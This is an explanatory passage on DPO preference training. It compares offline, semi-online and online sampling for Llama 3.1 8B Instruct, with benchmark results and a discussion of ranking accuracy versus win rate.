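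*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varies how often DPO gets fresh pairs. In the offline runs, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated all the responses before training. In the other runs, the researchers updated it every few steps or after every step as it generated responses. A reward model labelled responses to ordinary user prompts, and an answer checker labelled solutions to mathematics problems. The first two tests below evaluate models trained on user prompts, and the third evaluates models trained on mathematics.

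| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 27.8% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.2% | 53.7% |
| New samples every 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.0% | 57.2% |
| New samples every step | 83.1% | 50.4% | 58.7% |

The offline pairs also came from the starting model, so the difference is due to stale samples, not to responses written by other models. Part of it may be due to variety. The user-prompt runs had only 1,000 prompts and lasted up to 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes, so the offline model presumably saw the same responses repeatedly while the online model kept getting new ones. The mathematics runs drew on a pool of more than 250,000 problems, and the gap there was smaller.

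In the online and semi-online mathematics runs, the preferred responses did not lose much probability, and adding an imitation term did not help. But sampling from the model does not guarantee that displacement will be avoided. Razin and colleagues' analysis also covers pairs sampled this way, and a model's own samples can be very similar to each other.

A model with a higher win rate can still be worse in other respects. Online training on user prompts alone, for example, lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%.

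Fresh pairs also take more work, because a judge has to label them throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a compromise in which developers generate one batch from the current model before training and mix it with existing pairs.

It is less clear than the theory suggests whether ranking accuracy predicts win rate better on such pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues do not report ranking accuracy. Tang and colleagues found that their policies ranked their own samples by implicit reward no better than chance throughout training, even when trained online. They suggest that online policies rank poorly because a policy stops producing the alternatives once it learns to favour one kind of response, so the samples it has to rank keep changing. Ranking accuracy can therefore stay flat while the responses improve.
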